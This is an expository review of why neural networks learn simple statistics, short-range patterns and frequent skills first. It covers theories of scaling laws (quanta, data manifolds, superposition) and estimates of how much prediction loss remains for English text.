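*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) proposed that networks use simpler statistics of their data before more complex ones, a tendency called the distributional simplicity bias. For images, first-order statistics are the average values of single pixels. Second-order statistics, or covariances, describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at once.

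One analysis starts with a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes, and expands the change in its weights as a series in powers of those weights. The first term depends only on the difference between the averages of the two classes. The next term adds covariances, and a later one adds fourth-order statistics. In a simulation, the neuron first approached the classifier that uses only averages, then the one that also uses covariances, and finally the best possible classifier.

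To study deep networks, Refinetti and colleagues used three imitations of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The crudest imitation had the right averages and covariances for each class but was otherwise random. The other two came from image generators of increasing realism. The researchers trained an image-recognition network, ResNet18, on the real photographs and on each imitation, always from the same starting weights, and tested every version on real photographs. For about 50 training steps, the version trained on the crudest imitation was as accurate as the one trained on photographs. The versions trained on the other two imitations matched the one trained on photographs for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. During those first 50 or so steps, anything in the photographs beyond averages and covariances made no difference to accuracy.

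Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training networks on real data and testing them on altered data. In one test, they edited photographs of one class, such as birds, to have the averages and covariances of another, such as trucks. A network that ignored these statistics would almost never answer "truck", and one that guessed would do so 10% of the time. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network gave the answer that matched the edit more than 40% of the time. In another test, some networks early in training did better on images with independently drawn pixels than on real photographs. Both effects weakened later in training, often to below the level of guessing.

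For text, Belrose and colleagues proved that the counterparts of these statistics are the frequencies of single tokens (unigrams), pairs (bigrams) and longer combinations. They then tested Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, on random text that matched the training data's unigram or bigram frequencies. The loss reached its first low point earlier on the unigram text than on the bigram text, in both cases between about 64 and 256 training steps. Both losses then rose until about step 1,000. Belrose and colleagues suspect that more sophisticated features were displacing the early ones. The losses then fell again, apparently because the models could now infer a passage's statistics from the passage itself.

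Longer combinations are too numerous to count. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, avoided counting them by designing networks whose depth limits how many tokens can interact. With $n$ layers the limit is $2^{n-1} + 1$, so two layers allow 3 tokens to interact, four allow 9 and six allow 33. They trained these networks on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, and used the networks to generate imitations of the collection. The imitation limited to three-token interactions includes the passage "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

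Next they trained an ordinary network similar to BERT on the real stories and tested it on the imitations. Its loss on the three-token imitation hardly changed after 10,000 steps. On the nine-token imitation it levelled off after 30,000 steps, and on the 33-token imitation it was still falling at 100,000. A small network trained to predict the next token learned in the same sequence, and its loss on the low-order imitations levelled off within 500 steps. Generating the imitations may have left some unwanted correlations in them, but the sequence was the same in both types of network, and the BERT-like network also showed it on Wikipedia articles.

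Part of the explanation resembles the one for deep linear networks. In a simplified two-layer version of their design, Rende and colleagues found that the last layer can fit correlations between pairs of tokens immediately. The network needs the first layer to fit correlations among larger groups of tokens, but that layer changes at a rate proportional to its own weights, so it hardly changes while they are small.

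*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports the same bias in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, raises the possibility that networks favour the most frequent patterns rather than the simplest ones, and that frequent patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, tend to have simple statistics. In that case, networks could learn a frequent combination of five tokens before a rare pair.

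A low-order statistic can still reflect an abstract concept. Pairs of words reflect an article's topic, for example, since "goalkeeper" makes "penalty" more likely even several sentences later. A network could therefore learn something about topics from second-order statistics alone. It would probably learn sarcasm late, because sarcasm depends on several things at once.

### Short distances first

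Language is also hierarchical, with words forming phrases and phrases forming clauses. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model to study how networks learn nested structure. The model is an artificial grammar that generates strings from the top down. A symbol at the top expands into $s$ symbols, each of these expands in the same way, and after $L$ levels the resulting symbols are the visible tokens. Every symbol has $m$ possible expansions, which act as synonyms. The expansions are chosen at random when the grammar is made, and no two symbols share one, so anyone who knew the rules could work back from the tokens to the top symbol.

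In the first experiments, networks saw a whole string and had to identify the symbol at the top, which was one of $n_c$ classes. Deep networks needed about $n_c m^L$ examples. Two-layer networks needed a sizeable fraction of all possible strings, whose number grows exponentially with string length. The deep networks succeeded by becoming insensitive to swapping synonyms. They could detect synonyms because, for any given class, groups with the same parent symbol occur equally often. When Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues removed the correlations between groups and classes, deep networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings.

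With the class as the target, the networks learned all levels of the hierarchy at about the same amount of data. Predicting the next token spreads the levels out. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, trained networks to predict the last token of a string from the tokens before it. The last token is most strongly correlated with its immediate neighbours, which have the same parent. Tokens further away share only a higher ancestor with it, and each additional level weakens the correlation by a factor of $m$, because the grammar chooses among synonyms at random on the way down. As with real text, a network can use these correlations only once they exceed the sampling noise. For level $\ell$, the number of training examples $P$ therefore has to exceed

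$$P_\ell = \frac{v\, m^{2\ell - 1}}{1 - m/v^{s-1}},$$

where $v$ is the number of different symbols at each level.

One of their grammars had three levels, with 32 symbols per level and eight possible expansions per symbol, each into a group of two. The formula gives thresholds of about 340 examples for the lowest level, 22,000 for the middle one and 1.4 million for the top, so each level takes 64 times as much data as the one below. The levels' usefulness for prediction falls much more slowly than the data they require grows. Without any context, the last token could be any of 32. Using the lowest level narrows this to about 8.7 possibilities on average, adding the middle level leaves 3.1, and adding the top leaves 1.7. The middle level divides the possibilities by almost 3, compared with almost 4 for the lowest level, but a network learns it far later.

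A network that only memorised strings would do much worse, because this grammar can produce 67 million different strings of eight tokens, and the network would have to see them all to count how often each one occurs. If two pairs of tokens have the same correlation with the last token, a network can instead treat them as synonyms and replace both with one hidden symbol. The hidden symbols are more strongly correlated with the last token than the tokens below them are, so the network can group them in the same way to find the next level up.

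The experiments broadly agree with this account. As Cagnetta and Wyart increased the training data, the loss of their transformers fell in steps near the predicted thresholds. They also tested convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring inputs layer by layer, by replacing part of a string with another expansion of the same hidden symbol. Once the training data had passed the threshold for that symbol's level, the relevant layers stopped reacting to the change, so they had come to represent the hidden symbol rather than the particular tokens. However, Cagnetta and Wyart did not prove that gradient descent must find the shortcut. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026), which takes up the question of a proof, notes that the figure of $m^L$ for the number of training examples needed for classification also began as a conjecture based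 on experiments and informal arguments.

### From artificial grammars to real text

Comparing correlations with sampling noise does not require a grammar, so Cagnetta and Wyart could apply the method to lines from Shakespeare and to Wikipedia articles, which their networks read one character at a time. Networks with a short context stopped improving at the amount of data predicted from the correlations.

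Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues extended this to ordinary tokens when they derived their exponent for the reducible loss, $\gamma/(2\beta)$, where $P$ is now the number of training tokens. To measure $\beta$, they counted how often each token occurs $n$ places after each other token and subtracted the frequency expected if the two were independent, which gives a matrix for each distance $n$. The matrix's largest singular value measures the strongest association at that distance, and is the same kind of quantity that sets the learning time in a deep linear network. It fell roughly as $n^{-\beta}$, with $\beta = 0.88$ for TinyStories and 0.94 for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

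The other exponent, $\gamma$, describes how quickly the entropy of the next token approaches its limit as the context grows: $H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}$. Almost every long context occurs only once, so $H_n$ can't be estimated by counting. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues instead trained networks on increasing amounts of text and recorded their loss at each context length. The loss cannot fall below $H_n$, and for short contexts it had nearly stopped falling, so they used it as an estimate of $H_n$. This gave $\gamma = 0.325$ for TinyStories and 0.265 for WikiText. Networks of different designs gave compatible values, which suggests that $\gamma$ is a property of the text rather than the network.

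The usable context grows as $P^{1/(2\beta)}$, so ten times as much text extends it by a factor of about 3.7 for TinyStories and 3.4 for WikiText. The predicted exponents for the loss are 0.185 and 0.141, so halving the reducible loss would take about 42 times as much text for TinyStories and about 140 times as much for WikiText. The exponents fitted to the measured losses agreed with these predictions, within the margins of error, over most of the range. The theory also predicts that the loss curves for different context lengths have the same shape, and the measured curves nearly coincided after the researchers rescaled the amount of text by $n^{2\beta}$ and the loss by $n^{-\gamma}$.

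The derivation assumes that a network learns to make good use of the tokens within its range faster than the range grows. Otherwise, the slower process would set the exponent. The measurements support the assumption for contexts of up to 12 tokens, but Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues expect it to fail for shallow networks.

The evidence is weaker for WikiText than for TinyStories. The central estimate of $\gamma$ for WikiText comes from only the three shortest contexts, and $\beta$ describes how correlations decay only up to distances of about 32 tokens, after which they decay differently. In both datasets, the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens. The theory therefore has good support for spans of a few sentences, which are long enough for grammar and some meaning. Nobody has tested whether it also describes how networks learn the plot of a novel, or whether it holds with trillions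 of training tokens.

### Why the predicted orders differ

Networks learn the top split first in the family tree that Saxe and colleagues analysed, but they learn the top symbol last in the random hierarchy model. Properties in the family tree usually pass down the branches unchanged, so the broadest split shows up in many properties of every item. In the random hierarchy model, the choice among synonyms at each level dilutes the top symbol's influence until it barely affects any single token. Both theories predict that networks first learn whatever correlates most strongly with what they have to predict.

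If dilution is responsible, reducing it should make networks learn the top level earlier. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, tested transformers on a related grammar in which they could vary how many expansions each symbol effectively uses. The strings had four tokens and two levels of hidden structure, and the transformers had to predict the last token.

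With many expansions per symbol, the transformers learned one level at a time. The time they took to learn to use the neighbouring token grew in proportion to the number of symbols $V$, and the time to learn to use the first two tokens grew as $V^3$. With 48 symbols, the loss plateaued between the two stages while the number of training steps increased about a thousandfold. With a handful of expansions per symbol, the transformers learned both levels together, without a plateau, in a time that grew only as $\sqrt{V}$. So in grammars of the same depth, the most abstract variable can be learned very late or at the same time as the local ones.

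Learning time also depends on the training algorithm. These transformers used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adjusts the size of each update to the noise in it. For a simpler grammar with one level, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta calculated that the learning time of a linear model grows as $\sqrt{V}$ with few expansions and as $V$ with many. With plain gradient descent, it would grow as $V$ and $V^2$, respectively. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta have not yet explained the $V^3$ for the second stage.

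These theories imply that a human concept's abstractness does not by itself determine whether a network learns it early or late. A network should learn early whether a page is in French or English, because this abstract fact affects nearly every token. Whether a novel's narrator is lying may change only a few sentences, so a network should learn it late, even though readers can easily name the concept. The coarse-first result supports Wentworth's expectation only to the extent that human concepts produce the strongest correlations in text.

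The theories measure strength differently, however. For example, a network might learn both a relation between two words a hundred tokens apart and a pattern of three adjacent tokens. The distributional simplicity bias suggests that it learns the distant pair first, because the pair involves fewer tokens. The argument from distance suggests that it learns the adjacent three first. In accounts based on quanta, the order would depend on which is more often useful. None of these theories specifies how to weigh number of tokens, distance and frequency against one another, so none can predict when a network will learn a particular concept.

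These theories also rest on strong simplifications. The exact solution for deep linear networks requires uncorrelated inputs and small starting weights. In the random hierarchy model, every tree has the same shape, all expansions are equally likely and every group of symbols has only one possible parent. Many groups of English words have more than one. For example, "visiting relatives" can mean going to see relatives or relatives who are visiting, and a reader may need the wider context to decide which. In real text, then, the higher levels sometimes help to identify the lower ones.

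## Scaling accounts based on how often knowledge is used

A network's average loss falls smoothly as the network grows, yet particular abilities can appear abruptly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain both by supposing that a network's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, such as the capital of Peru, or a procedure, such as adding four-digit numbers. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and the average loss looks smooth because it combines a huge number of small jumps. They propose that networks learn quanta in order of how often each one helps with prediction, starting with the most frequently useful.

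### From frequencies to a power law

Suppose that the $k$-th most useful quantum helps to predict a randomly chosen token with probability

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)},$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over all $k$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the simplest version of the model, each token depends on only one quantum, and having that quantum always saves the same number of bits, $s$. A network that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has an excess loss equal to $s$ times the total frequency of the quanta it lacks:

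$$L_n - L_\infty = s\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx \frac{s}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}\int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{s}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the first quantum accounts for 38% of all use. Once a network has learned the first 100 quanta, the rest account for about 7.7% of use, and after 10,000 they account for about 0.8%. The 9,900 quanta in between together account for less than a fifth as much use as the first one.

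Michaud and colleagues find nearly the same power law, with a logarithmic correction, when they drop the assumption of equal savings and let rare quanta save more bits. Rare quanta would save more if each one predicted a particular rare token, because rare tokens are more surprising.

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a network with $N$ parameters has room for a number of quanta proportional to $N$, and the excess loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If a network learns a quantum once it has been trained on some fixed number of examples that use it, the rarest quantum it learns from $D$ examples has a rank proportional to $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and the excess loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, going from 100 quanta to 10,000 takes 100 times the parameters but 1,000 times the examples, because each additional quantum turns up less often than the one before.

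Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, had already derived this data exponent for a learner that only memorises. In Hutter's model, each example has one feature, such as a word, which fully determines the right answer. The learner stores every example and makes an error only when it meets a new feature. If feature $i$ has probability $\theta_i$, the expected error after $n$ examples is

$$\sum_i \theta_i (1-\theta_i)^n,$$

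the chance that the next feature is one that has never come up. When $\theta_i$ falls as $i^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the error falls as $n^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. Most of the remaining error comes from features with a probability of around $1/n$, which a learner would expect to have met about once.

Hutter also tried probabilities that fall exponentially with rank, much faster than any power law. The error still followed a power law, with an exponent of 1. A power law in the error is therefore weak evidence that the underlying frequencies follow one too, so any test of the theory has to examine the exponents or the individual quanta.

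### Tests on artificial skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on a task with known quanta. Each input contained 100 random bits and a marker for one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask had its own set of three random bits, and the network had to compute whether the number of 1s among them was odd or even. The subtask frequencies followed the power law above with $\alpha = 0.4$, so the most common subtask made up about 35% of the examples and the rarest about 0.006%. Since every subtask had the same form, they differed mainly in frequency.

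Small networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask stayed level for a while and then dropped suddenly, while the average over all 500 fell smoothly. The theory assumes that a subtask one-tenth as common takes ten times as long to learn, but in these networks it took about 6.5 times as long. As a result, the loss fell as a power of training steps with an exponent of about 0.45 rather than the predicted 0.29. The exponent for parameters was lower than predicted when $\alpha$ was small and higher when $\alpha$ was large, perhaps because larger networks are also easier to train.

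*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) suggests why learning happens in stages. In a layered network, the parameters useful for a frequent skill change much faster than those useful for a rare one. The network can therefore finish learning the frequent skill before it makes much progress on the rare one, even though both use the same neurons. Similarly, the strongest mode grows first in a deep linear network.

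Frequency alone does not explain the order in which networks learn skills when one skill builds on another. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained networks on four simple subtasks, each about a different set of four bits, and a composite subtask about all sixteen bits. All five were equally common, but the networks learned the simple ones first. Within two billion examples, 27 of 40 networks trained on all five subtasks learned the composite one, but none of 40 networks trained only on the composite did, even though they saw it five times as often.

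A likely explanation is that the first layer computes the four simple answers and the second layer combines them, so the network never has to learn a rule about sixteen bits directly. Networks with only one hidden layer learned the composite task more slowly and less often. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark call the task fairly contrived and do not know how strong the effect is in real data. If some language skills also build on simpler ones, a network could learn a rare skill with simple components before a common one whose components it has not yet learned.

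Dependencies can also change the shape of the learning curve. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's independent features with the random hierarchy model, the artificial grammar in which symbols expand over several levels. When a network must identify the top symbol and all expansions are equally common, the error follows an S-shaped curve around one critical amount of data instead of falling as a power law.

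### Tests on language models

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of real text. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from internal vectors. Across the six smallest models, average loss fell as a power law in parameter count with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model did not fit the trend.

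The losses on individual tokens were more informative. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, and their share grew with model size. Tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits contributed most of the average loss. On some tokens, the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, as expected if predicting the token depends on a single quantum. On most tokens, it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues call the first kind of token monogenic and the second polygenic, terms borrowed from genetics.

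Polygenic tokens fit the hypothesis only if several quanta contribute to the same prediction. This makes the hypothesis harder to test, because with enough quanta per token it can fit almost any smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption and that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one network of each size, so some of the sudden drops could be noise.

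They then tried to find the quanta. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, leaving out those it could have copied from earlier in the passage. For each token, they calculated the gradient, which gives how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. If two predictions use the same mechanism, their gradients should point in similar directions, so they grouped tokens by the angle between gradients.

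Many of the groups, though not all, made sense to a human reader. One contained different numbers that continued a numerical sequence. In a model trained on TinyStories, one group consisted of commas after time phrases such as "A few moments later" and another of nouns that had already appeared in the story. These are human-scale abstractions, or close to it. But the groups included only tokens that the smallest model already predicted well, so they show what sort of thing such a network learns early, not what it had yet to learn. It is also unclear whether the groups that made no sense were unnamed regularities or failures of the grouping method.

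The frequencies can be estimated from the sizes of the groups. If $\alpha$ is 0.083, a logarithmic plot of size against rank should have a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and call the result very roughly compatible with the theory. Their method gave a slope of about −1.1 on the artificial subtasks, where the true slope was −1.4.

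This uncertainty matters a great deal for the question of what remains to be learned. The formula for the excess loss gives the following shares of use that a network has not yet learned:

| Exponent $\alpha$ | After 100 quanta | After 10,000 | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.083, from Pythia losses | 65% | 44% | 30% |
| 0.24, from gradient groups | 29% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.34, from Hoffmann and colleagues | 17% | 4% | 0.8% |

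The exponent in the theory describes how the loss above the irreducible loss falls, and Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their 0.34 the same way. The 0.083 appears to describe the whole loss, which always falls more slowly, and this would explain part of the disagreement. With 0.34, the expected slope of the group sizes would be −1.34, slightly closer to the measured −1.24. So the rare quanta could make up almost half of what there is to learn or only a small remainder, depending partly on how much of the loss is irreducible.

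### Finer resolution everywhere

Another family of theories does not divide knowledge into separate pieces. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) model inputs as points on a $d$-dimensional surface, the data manifold. Nearby points require similar predictions. A network with $N$ parameters divides the surface into roughly $N$ regions and makes a simple approximation within each.

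If each region has width $w$, then $N$ is proportional to $w^{-d}$. A straight-line approximation to a smooth curve has an error proportional to $w^2$, and the excess loss grows with the square of the error, so it is proportional to $w^4$. Substituting for $w$ gives

$$L - L_\infty \propto N^{-4/d}.$$

Halving the width of every region cuts the excess loss to a sixteenth but takes $2^d$ times as many parameters, where $d is the number of dimensions of the surface. That is four times as many for two dimensions and about a million billion times as many for 50, which would explain why the loss of language models falls so slowly and over such a wide range of sizes.

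Sharma and Kaplan estimated $d$ from the distances between neighbouring points in a trained network's final layer. For networks that learned to imitate another network with a controlled number of inputs, the exponent matched $4/d$ closely. The match was worse for language models, where an earlier measured exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions but Sharma and Kaplan found at least 90. The theory allows the loss to fall faster than $4/d$ when the data have a simple structure, so the language-model result is consistent with the theory but gives it little support.

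Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to data. As the number of training examples $D$ grows, the distance from a new input to the nearest example shrinks as $D^{-1/d}$. They call this regime resolution-limited. In a second regime, which they call variance-limited, either the data or the network is already so large that the remaining error comes from random variation around a limit, and the exponent is 1 regardless of the data.

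In one of their experiments on images, they merged the classes that a network had to recognise into broader ones, and the scaling exponent did not change. Changing the images themselves or adding noise to them had a strong effect on it. At least for these images, networks improved at the same proportional rate on coarse human categories as on finer ones.

For text, the resolution account suits the refinement of concepts that a network already has. A small network, for example, might distinguish only favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, while a larger one might distinguish dozens of degrees of enthusiasm. Most of these degrees have no name, but each still determines whether the review is favourable. This structure is finer only in that it subdivides the human concept, which remains intact.

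Sharma and Kaplan mention that the surface might be shaped like a pancake, very thin in some directions. A network with large regions would treat the surface as flat, because it would gain nothing from distinguishing points across the thickness. Once the regions became small enough, the network could improve further only by representing the thickness as an additional dimension. A larger network would then learn a variable that smaller networks lacked, and people might not recognise that variable.

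The two families of theory may describe different kinds of data. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives both from percolation theory, which studies how random links join points into clusters. With few links, the data form many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and these clusters behave like quanta. Above a critical density of links, one cluster dominates and behaves like the surface that Sharma and Kaplan describe.

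### Many features in too little space

Both accounts leave out how a network stores what it learns. A language model may have to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more abstract features, in a vector with a few thousand dimensions. It can do this by giving features nearly perpendicular directions, an arrangement called superposition. This causes interference, because an active feature also produces a weak signal along the directions of the others.

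*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies a small network that compresses a list of features into $m$ dimensions and then reconstructs it. Adjusting a term that shrinks or grows the weights during training controlled the degree of superposition, or how many features the network stored in those dimensions. With little superposition, the network stored the most frequent features and left out the rest. The loss then depended on the total frequency of the missing features, as in the quantization model, and followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did.

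With strong superposition, the network stored all the features, and the loss came from interference between them. When many directions share $m$ dimensions, their average squared overlap is about $1/m$, so doubling the width roughly halves this part of the loss. The result held for several very different frequency distributions and failed only when a few features were much more common than the others. Frequent features were still represented better, since their directions overlapped less.

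Real language models seem closer to the second case. Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated tokens as the features and found that overlaps in the final layer shrank roughly as $1/m$, and that the part of the loss that depends on model size fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Token frequencies fall roughly as $1/k$, so if tokens were the quanta, $\alpha$ would be close to zero and the frequency account would predict hardly any improvement with size.

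But tokens are the most visible features a language model has, and its quanta could be distributed quite differently. The small network also reconstructs its input rather than predicting anything. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, concludes that the measurements support an interpretation of the final layer but do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. A more direct test would check whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the network's width or how often features occur.

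If strong superposition is the right description, the question of which features a network learns first has to take into account how clearly it represents them. A small network might already represent a rare distinction, but so faintly and with so much interference that it hardly improves prediction. A larger network would represent the same distinction more clearly without adding new ones. The experiments with the small network provide little evidence about the order in which features are learned, because Liu and colleagues analysed it after the loss had levelled off.

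### What the exponents can decide

The accounts predict different relations between the exponents for data and parameters. In the quantization model, the loss must fall more slowly with data than with parameters, since $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ is smaller than $\alpha$. In the version of the resolution account that Bahri and colleagues worked out for linear models, the two exponents are equal. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.34 for parameters implies 0.25 for data under the quantization model. They measured 0.28, which slightly favours that model. However, a later refit of the same losses gave 0.37 for data, and Liu and colleagues use 0.35 for parameters, which favours equal exponents. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents across many earlier studies and found them too messy to support or contradict their theory.

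*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem with training steps, where the quantization model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls. The paper proposes a Domino model, in which the network learns skills one after another. This model predicts equal exponents for steps and parameters, which seems to agree better with published results. However, both models predict an exponent of zero if frequencies fall as $1/k$.

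Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that looking for the frequencies behind the exponents is mostly a mistake. They propose that the excess loss of a large, well-trained language model follows

$$L - L_\infty = C_1\,\tau^{-1/3} + C_2\,m^{-1} + C_3\,\ell^{-1},$$

where $\tau$ is training time weighted by the size of the updates, $m$ is the width and $\ell$ the number of layers. The first exponent comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. As the predictions approach near-certainty, the gradients shrink and progress slows. The second comes from superposition, and the third from layers that do similar work and average out one another's errors. In this account, the frequencies of features affect the constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ and leave the exponents alone.

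Liu and Gore fitted the formula to the Pythia models at 13 checkpoints each. When they let the exponent for training time vary, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37 for the four models they tried. Michaud and colleagues had obtained values between 0.037 and 0.06 from the training curves of the same family. The results probably differ mainly because Liu and Gore first subtracted a separately fitted final loss for each model. Pythia provides weaker evidence for the other two exponents because it covers a limited range of sizes, but the formula also fits the networks of Hoffmann and colleagues and the Farseer family.

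The conflict may arise partly because the exponents apply to different stages of training. The exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues derived from the statistics of text lie between 0.14 and 0.19, well below a third. Liu and Gore suggest that such data-dependent exponents apply early, while a network's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and that the fixed exponents apply once the predictions become sharp. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simple trained model, where the exponent depended on the statistics of the data only when the features were not mixed together in superposition.

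If Liu and Gore are right, the shape of the loss curve shows almost nothing about what a network has yet to learn. They calculate that when developers divide computing power optimally between model size and data, half of the reducible loss comes from incomplete training, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth. None of these shares corresponds to a type of knowledge. A data exponent of one third would not rule out quanta, because the quantization model predicts the same number when $\alpha = 0.5$. The parameter exponent would distinguish the two accounts, since in that case the quantization model predicts 0.5 and Liu and Gore predict one third.

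### Rare, difficult and fine

Even if networks do learn by frequency and leave a long tail of rare quanta unlearned, much of that tail could be human knowledge, such as the names of parish councillors, the vocabulary of a minor dialect or the way an organ builder tunes a reed. It could also consist of regularities that nobody has noticed. We can't tell which from the quantization model, because it orders quanta only by how often they help.

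A regularity that helps predict one token in a billion would come up about 1,400 times in the text that Hoffmann and colleagues used for their largest network, but a person reading without sleep would meet it about once in six years. Nobody could discover it by reading. People can know the organ builder's method because they learned it in a workshop, but a pattern that exists only in text would probably go unnoticed, however much it helped. This gives some reason to expect more unnamed structure among rarer regularities. However, people write the text, and much of what is rare in it is there because a writer had a concept that few others have. Which effect is larger is an empirical question that neither the measured exponents nor the gradient groups help answer.

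Rarity is also easy to confuse with difficulty. The name of a village's only pub seldom appears in print, but a network can learn it by storing a single association. The composite subtask on sixteen bits was as common as the subtasks it combined, but far harder. Long multiplication is difficult for a network that predicts one token at a time, even though it is a concept familiar to schoolchildren.

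Fineness is also a separate property, because it depends on which concepts people have. The variable that Jerpelea inserted into ordinary-looking prose had no name in any language, but it influenced every token, and a small network learned part of it. In the quantization model's terms, it was among the most frequent things in that text.

To test whether having a name affects when a network learns a regularity, researchers would need to compare named and unnamed regularities that are equally common and save the same number of bits. They could look for unnamed ones among the gradient groups that made no sense to a human reader, as long as the same groups also appeared in separately trained networks.

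## How much prediction loss is left to remove

In 1951, Claude Shannon measured how well people predict English. His subjects read part of a passage and guessed the next character, either one of 26 letters or a space, until they got it right. Shannon recorded how many guesses each character took. If all 27 characters were equally likely, each would carry 4.75 bits. Shannon estimated that with 100 characters of context, each carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. The usual summary is about one bit per character, which makes printed English about 80% redundant.

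Shannon could give only bounds on the entropy because guesses show how readers rank the candidates but not how confident they are. Suppose a reader is certain of the next character half the time, and otherwise sees two candidates, with chances of 60% and 40%. The entropy is then 0.49 bits per character. But the record shows only that the first guess was right 80% of the time and the second 20%. From these totals, Shannon's formulas give a lower bound of 0.40 bits and an upper bound of 0.72.

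In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King got round this problem by asking people to bet. Their subjects divided their capital among the 27 characters at odds of 27 for 1. A subject who had put a fraction $q$ of it on the right character therefore ended the round with $27q$ times as much. If a subject starts with 1 unit and has $S_n$ after $n$ characters, then

$$\log_2 27 - \frac{1}{n}\log_2 S_n = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 q(x_i).$$

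The right-hand side is the cross-entropy loss of a person instead of a network. Cover and King's estimate was about 1.3 bits per character. Because people do not know the true probabilities, this is an upper bound on the entropy, as any network's loss is.

Lower bounds are much harder to obtain. Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 bits per letter assumes that people guess in the best possible order. If they overlook a regularity, the calculated bound rises and can exceed the true entropy, so a better predictor could get below 0.6 bits.

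It was also unclear how much context matters. Shannon thought the entropy levelled off after about 100 characters. Wolfgang Hilberg later argued that the same data fit a decline in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of characters of context (recounted in Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026, *Large language models and the entropy of English*). If that decline never stopped, the entropy per character would approach zero, and almost every character far enough into a text would be predictable.

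### Two floors from one set of networks

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a floor of $E = 1.69$ nats per token to their networks' losses. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so at four to five characters per token, the floor is roughly 0.5 to 0.6 bits per character, around the bottom of Shannon's range. The comparison is loose because the texts differ and Shannon's subjects saw less context than the networks did.

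Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues' largest network, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their formula predicts a loss of 1.94 nats for it, of which about 0.083 comes from its finite size and 0.163 from its finite data. Together, these two reducible parts make up about 13% of the predicted loss.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted the same formula again. They recovered 240 of the losses from a published chart, reading each network's size and computing power from the position of its point, and its loss from the colour. Their floor is higher, at 1.82 nats, with a standard error of 0.03. Applying each version of the formula to Chinchilla gives the following values, in nats per token:

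| Version of the fit | Floor $E$ | From finite size | From finite data | Reducible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 13% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 12% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 8% |

Nearly all of the change is in the data term. Rounding explains a small part of it. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a data exponent of 0.2849 but printed 0.28, which noticeably inflates the term with so many tokens. Most of the change arose because their fitting program stopped before finding the best values, as they later confirmed to Besiroglu and colleagues.

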